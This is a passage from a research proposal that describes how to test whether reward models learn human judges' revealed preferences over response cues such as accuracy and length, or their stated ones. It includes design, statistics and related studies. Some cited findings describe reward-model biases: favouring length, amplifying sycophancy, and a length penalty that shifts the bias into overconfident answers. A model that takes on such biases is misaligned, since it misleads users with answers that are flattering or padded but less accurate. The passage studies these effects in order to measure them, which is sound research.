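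Each pair would compare two versions of a response that are opposite on all five cues. For example, if A is accurate, unclear, long, in prose and agreeable, B is inaccurate, clear, short, in list form and disagreeable. There are 2⁵ = 32 such pairs, counting the two on-screen orders separately. Using them equally often makes the cues independent, so the longer response is the accurate one half the time.

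Judges would also repeat 80 of the pairs several days later as a check on their consistency. At a minute per pair, each judge would need about 15 hours. At $14 an hour, the rate for participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, all 40 judges would cost about $8,200.

### Asking for the weights

After the last comparison, each judge would divide 100 points among the five cues. The form should show an example of each cue at both levels, because giving length 10 points means little unless the judge knows whether a long answer has 20 extra words or 200. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend examples, since people who agree on a value such as helpfulness may disagree about what the word means.

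A few weeks later, each of the 40 judges would see 12 charts, one showing their own revealed weights, and pick the three that looked most familiar, as Harries's doctors did. If all the judges were guessing, about 10 would have their own chart among their three, and the chance of 16 or more doing so would be about 3%.

Another option is to infer weights from a few reference comparisons. If someone prefers an accurate, short answer to an inaccurate, long one, accuracy must count for more than length, other things being equal. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tried this with 80 evaluators, using up to eight of each person's earlier comparisons. The resulting limits on the weights settled only 110 more of 4,847 new cases than a rule that requires no weights. A few comparisons evidently leave a wide range of weights possible, so this method could supplement the points but not replace them.

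### Training the reward models

The researchers would train separate reward models on each judge's 400 labels, and others on all 16,000 labels together. They would train every model twice, once from a Llama base model and once from a Gemma base model, to see whether the base model affects the weights.

Four hundred labels may be too few for ordinary training. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned four model judges on 256 labels from each data source, accuracy changed by −2.1 to +1.9 percentage points. When they kept the judges' ratings of each attribute fixed and refit only the weights, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 4.1 points. But a model that can only reweight named cues is a policy-capturing regression, so it would recover the revealed weights almost by construction.

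*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) offers a better compromise. A neural network learns a set of unnamed features from everyone's labels, and a logistic regression then fits each judge's weights on those features. About 30 labels were enough to adapt this model to a new judge. The proposed study should include both this kind of model and ordinary fine-tuning, because if it tested only fine-tuning and that failed, the reason might just be too little data.

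Finally, each reward model would score the 400 test pairs, and the researchers would fit the same regression to its choices as to the judges' choices.

### Comparing the three sets of weights

| If reward models learn | Model trained on one judge | Model trained on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed weights | Matches that judge's revealed weights, with either base model | Matches a regression on everyone's choices |
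| Stated weights | Comes closer to the judge's stated weights than the judge's own choices do | Comes closer to the average stated weights than the pooled choices do |
| Neither | Differs from both by more than sampling error, perhaps in a way that depends on the base model | Differs from both in the same way |

If a model moves towards its judge's stated weights, as in the second row, something other than the labels must have contributed, because the labels record only choices. For instance, the base model might already favour accuracy, as most people say they do. To check, the researchers should also compare each model with the stated weights of the other 39 judges. If it is just as close to theirs, it reflects a common view of good answers rather than anything specific to its own judge.

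Weller and Barkett's *Whose Alignment?* (2026) has already compared policies in this way, using organisations instead of individual judges. They had a language model code 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions on the right to a fair trial for 45 yes-or-no cues, such as whether there had been a delay. Ten language models then decided the same cases. Weller and Barkett fitted one regression to the court's decisions and one to each model's, then calculated the cosine similarity between the court's weights and each model's. This is 1 for weights in identical proportions, 0 for unrelated weights and −1 for opposite ones.

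The cosines ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Models with weights closer to the court's also reached the court's verdict more often (correlation 0.85). When the prompt described the court's fitted weights, GPT-5.4-nano's cosine rose by 0.91.

The results were different for 1,000 cases from a German dataset that Weller and Barkett treat as a bank's past credit decisions. The cosines of five models ranged from −0.25 to 0.06, and describing the bank's weights never raised one above 0.21. The models gave more weight to loan duration and the applicant's checking account, as instructed, but not to sex or to being a foreign worker. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases, even though that cue's share of its fitted weights fell from 0.15 to 0.03. However, the models only read a description of the policy, and a reward model trained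 on thousands of the bank's decisions might have learned the discriminatory weights too.

The cosine also has a weakness for the proposed study, because it can be high for weights that differ in important ways. The invented judge's stated weights (60, 30 and 10 for accuracy, clarity and length) and revealed weights (30, 20 and 50) have a cosine of 0.69. It would be more informative to measure how far the model has moved from the revealed weights r towards the stated weights s. If m is the model's weights,

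t = (m − r) · (s − r) / |s − r|²

where the dot means multiplying the differences cue by cue and adding the results. A t of 0 means no movement, and 1 means the model has moved all the way. A model with weights of 40, 25 and 35 would have a t of (10 × 30 + 5 × 10 + 15 × 40) / 2,600 = 0.37. The researchers must also report how far the model is from the line between r and s. The earlier model with weights of 10, 80 and 10 has a t of 0.62, which looks like substantial movement towards the stated weights. But it is 68 points away from the line, while the stated and revealed weights are only 51 points apart.

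Random error in r appears in both brackets of the formula, so it makes t positive even for a model that has learned the true revealed weights. The bias would be small for the invented judge, but very large for a judge whose stated and revealed weights nearly agree. Estimating r separately from each half of the test pairs, and using one estimate in each bracket, removes most of this bias. Judges with good self-insight would still be of little use in deciding between the first two answers, because both answers predict nearly the same weights for them.

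### How many pairs?

Each pair adds p(1 − p) to the information about a standardised weight, where p is the chance that the judge picks A. This is 0.25 at even odds, so after n pairs the standard error of the weight is about

1 / √(0.25n) = 2 / √n

The standard error is 0.2 with 100 pairs and 0.1 with 400, since halving it always takes four times as many pairs. An easy pair, which the judge would decide the same way 95% of the time, provides only about a fifth as much information as one that could go either way equally often. The errors in the inaccurate responses should therefore be noticeable but not absurd.

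Suppose the invented judge's revealed weights on the logistic scale are 0.6 for accuracy, 0.4 for clarity, 1.0 for length and zero for the other two cues. Some pairs are then fairly easy to judge, and 400 pairs give a standard error of about 0.12. Because the weights add up to 2, that equals about 6 points out of 100. The 40-point gap between the judge's stated and revealed weights on length would be obvious.

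Small distortions in a reward model would be harder to detect. A model trained on 400 of the judge's labels has a similar sampling error, so the difference between judge and model has a standard error of about 8.5 points. For any one judge, the study could detect only distortions of about 17 points or more. Averaging the differences over 40 judges reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points, which is small enough to detect a modest bias shared by all the models.

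### Allowing for inconsistent judges

The repeated pairs would show how much agreement to expect between a reward model and inconsistent judges. Suppose a judge gives their usual answer with probability q. The chance of giving the same answer twice is q² + (1 − q)². In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices, which corresponds to a q of 0.8. Even a reward model that always predicted each judge's usual answer could match only 80% of their choices. If some pairs were harder than others, the limit would be lower.

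Inconsistency also makes the weights harder to measure. If the invented judge were half as consistent, all the logistic weights would halve, but the standard error would hardly change. Estimating the proportions equally well would then take about three times as many pairs.

The same problem limits correlations between judges and their models. If judges' true weights on length have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each weight is estimated with a standard error of 0.12, the reliability of the estimates is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.12²) = 0.86. Even if each model's weights had the same sampling error and training added no distortion, the correlation between judges' estimated weights and their own models' weights would average only 0.86. With 100 training pairs and 100 test pairs, it would be 0.61. In PRISM, with only a couple of dozen ratings per person, individual weights were almost entirely noise.

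Model judges are much easier to measure. Cao and colleagues had up to 50,013 pairs per judge, and the weights from separate halves of the data agreed, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99.

### Artificial judges with known weights

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should run the whole study with artificial judges. A program would choose between the responses by weighting the criteria, for example, 30, 20 and 50, with random mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers would train reward models on the program's labels, then use regression to capture the models' policies, as they would in the study with people. If the models' estimated weights were 40, 30 and 30, a similar gap in the study with people would be weak evidence about human judgment, because the training or the regression would be the likely cause.

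Researchers have used artificial judges, but usually to test how well reward models predict judges' choices rather than whether they recover judges' weights. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large reward model instead of people to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on the labels. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, each artificial judge rewarded or penalized each of 13 measurable features, such as length and the number of adverbs. The model with shared features predicted about 70% of a new judge's choices from ten examples. Refitting only the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model did not improve its predictions, which suggests that pooling had discarded features on which the judges disagreed.

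Neither design could fully test whether training preserves the relative importance of criteria. The 13 features all had weights of +1 or −1, so no feature mattered more to a judge than any other. Both designs also used labels without the random mistakes that show how strongly a judge prefers one response to another. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) is a closer precedent for this step because it tested how accurately its method recovered simulated preferences before applying it to hotel ratings.

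Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained language models to make choices based on known weights and then asked the models to report those weights. They invented 100 characters who each made one type of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, on attributes such as ceiling height. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights. They then used logistic regression on the models' choices in 50 new decisions per character to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

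| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and reported weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row gives some support to the view that models learn revealed weights from choices, though the test was easy, with five named, numerical attributes and no mistakes in the choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have produced accurate reports just by guessing what people usually want. Without the fine-tuning, the models' reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the learned weights.

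Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report accurately on half the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved their reports on decisions for which they had never learned special weights. GPT-4o's correlation on these decisions rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The proposed study could use this method with generative reward models, which can answer questions about their own weights, unlike ordinary reward models.

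### Reversing the usual correlation

The researchers can recreate the usual correlation between length and accuracy without collecting more labels. In about 200 of a judge's 400 training pairs, the longer response is also the more accurate one. They would train one reward model on those 200 pairs and 22 of the others, which gives a correlation of 0.8 between length and accuracy. They would train a second model on 222 pairs drawn at random from the same 400, in which length and accuracy are nearly independent.

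The test pairs divide in the same way. The table shows how often each set of weights from the example of the invented judge would favour the accurate response, assuming the weights sum to 2 on the logistic scale.

| Weights | Accurate response is longer | Accurate response is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 79% | 72% |
| Revealed | 82% | 41% |
| Neither (10, 80, 10) | 56% | 50% |

The stated and revealed weights give almost the same result when the accurate response is longer, but their results differ by 31 percentage points when it is shorter.

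*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) used this design for models that rate image quality. For each of four irrelevant cues, it trained one model on data in which the cue correlated with people's ratings and another on data in which it didn't. When the cue still correlated with quality in the test data, the first model's rank correlation with people's ratings was higher by 0.026 to 0.069. When the test data reversed the relationship, the first model did worse than the second for all four cues.

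A model that depends on a cue can still be accurate when the cue is absent. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice questions with annotations that pointed to an answer. The more reliable the annotations were in training, the more often the models later followed misleading ones, yet they still answered well when there was no annotation.

If a model trained on one judge's 222 correlated pairs gets the reversed pairs wrong, the reason may be that only 22 of its pairs separated accuracy from length. The pooled model would have 880 such pairs, so if it also gave length too much weight, lack of data would be a less convincing explanation.

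### Choosing the best of many responses

The last check is to use each reward model as developers do. Researchers would have a chatbot write 16 responses to each prompt, select the one the reward model scores highest, and measure how the selected responses differ from the average response. If the cues were independent and normally distributed, the mean difference would be the following numbers of standard deviations.

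| Weights | Accuracy | Clarity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | +1.56 | +0.78 | +0.26 |
| Revealed | +0.86 | +0.57 | +1.43 |
| Neither (10, 80, 10) | +0.22 | +1.74 | +0.22 |

A chatbot's own responses won't have independent cues. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an exact formula that covers the general case:

change in a cue = N × Cov(cue, U^(N − 1))

N is the number of responses, and U is the share of possible responses that score no higher than the given response. With N = 16, U^15 is about 0.00003 for a response at the median and 0.86 for one at the 99th percentile. The change therefore depends almost entirely on which cues accompany the highest scores.

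It also means that a cue can increase among the winners even if the score gives it no weight. If accuracy and length correlate at 0.8, selecting on accuracy alone would still make the winners 1.41 standard deviations longer. The researchers should therefore also pick two sets of winners from the same responses, one using the judge's stated weights and one using the revealed weights, and check which set the reward model's winners resemble more.

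They should also measure qualities outside the list of five. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but more overconfident, and it did worse on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish removing a bias from moving it to another feature. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy while selecting or training against the reward, with at least two different starting models.

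### What could spoil the study

Rewriting is the weakest part of the design. Using one language model to write all the versions cancels some side effects of rewriting, as in the double rewriting of Reber and colleagues. But the model might still make every disagreeable answer sound colder, so independent readers should compare a sample of the versions and list any unintended differences.

As another check, the proposed study could vary a cue that ought to have no effect, such as whether a response starts with a vowel (borrowed from Reber and colleagues). A clear weight on that cue would mean that something else had changed with it.

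Weller and Barkett acknowledge that cues missing from their list could change their results. Random assignment reduces this risk here, because an unlisted cue can bias a weight only if it changes along with one of the five cues. But the weights would still describe artificial responses. Extra length in this study is mostly padding, whereas in ordinary responses it often adds useful detail. Each judge should therefore also compare 100 pairs of ordinary responses, to test whether the weights from the artificial pairs predict those choices.

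A low weight on accuracy could also mean that the judge missed the errors, rather than didn't care about them. People often see the same differences between responses even when they disagree about which is better. In 21 cases that Cao and colleagues selected for disagreement, seven people agreed on 92.8% of comparisons of single attributes but only 57.6% of overall choices. Accuracy may be an exception. When two model judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 85.9% for attributes in general. Asking judges to look for errors in some of the pairs at the end of the study would help show whether they had missed the errors or didn't care about them.

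Fatigue is likely over 15 hours of comparisons. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled text in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, though one person's trend was weak. Agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. Short sessions would help, and each should mix training and test pairs so that judgments made while tired aren't concentrated in one set. The researchers could also compare the weights from the first and last sessions.

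Asking people about their values may change how they judge. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate the harmfulness of ambiguous social media posts on a scale from 1 to 5. Some first discussed their own experience of the topic with a chatbot, which turned the conversation into a short personal narrative they could consult while rating. This group gave an average rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the others, and agreed with one another less. Some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, but that would more likely have made their ratings more alike.

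Dividing 100 points is a much milder intervention than an interview, but a judge who has just given accuracy 60 points might feel obliged to choose accordingly, so in this design judges divide the points after the comparisons. If a random half of the judges also divided the points before their first comparison, any difference between the two groups' revealed weights would show how much stating criteria changes choices.
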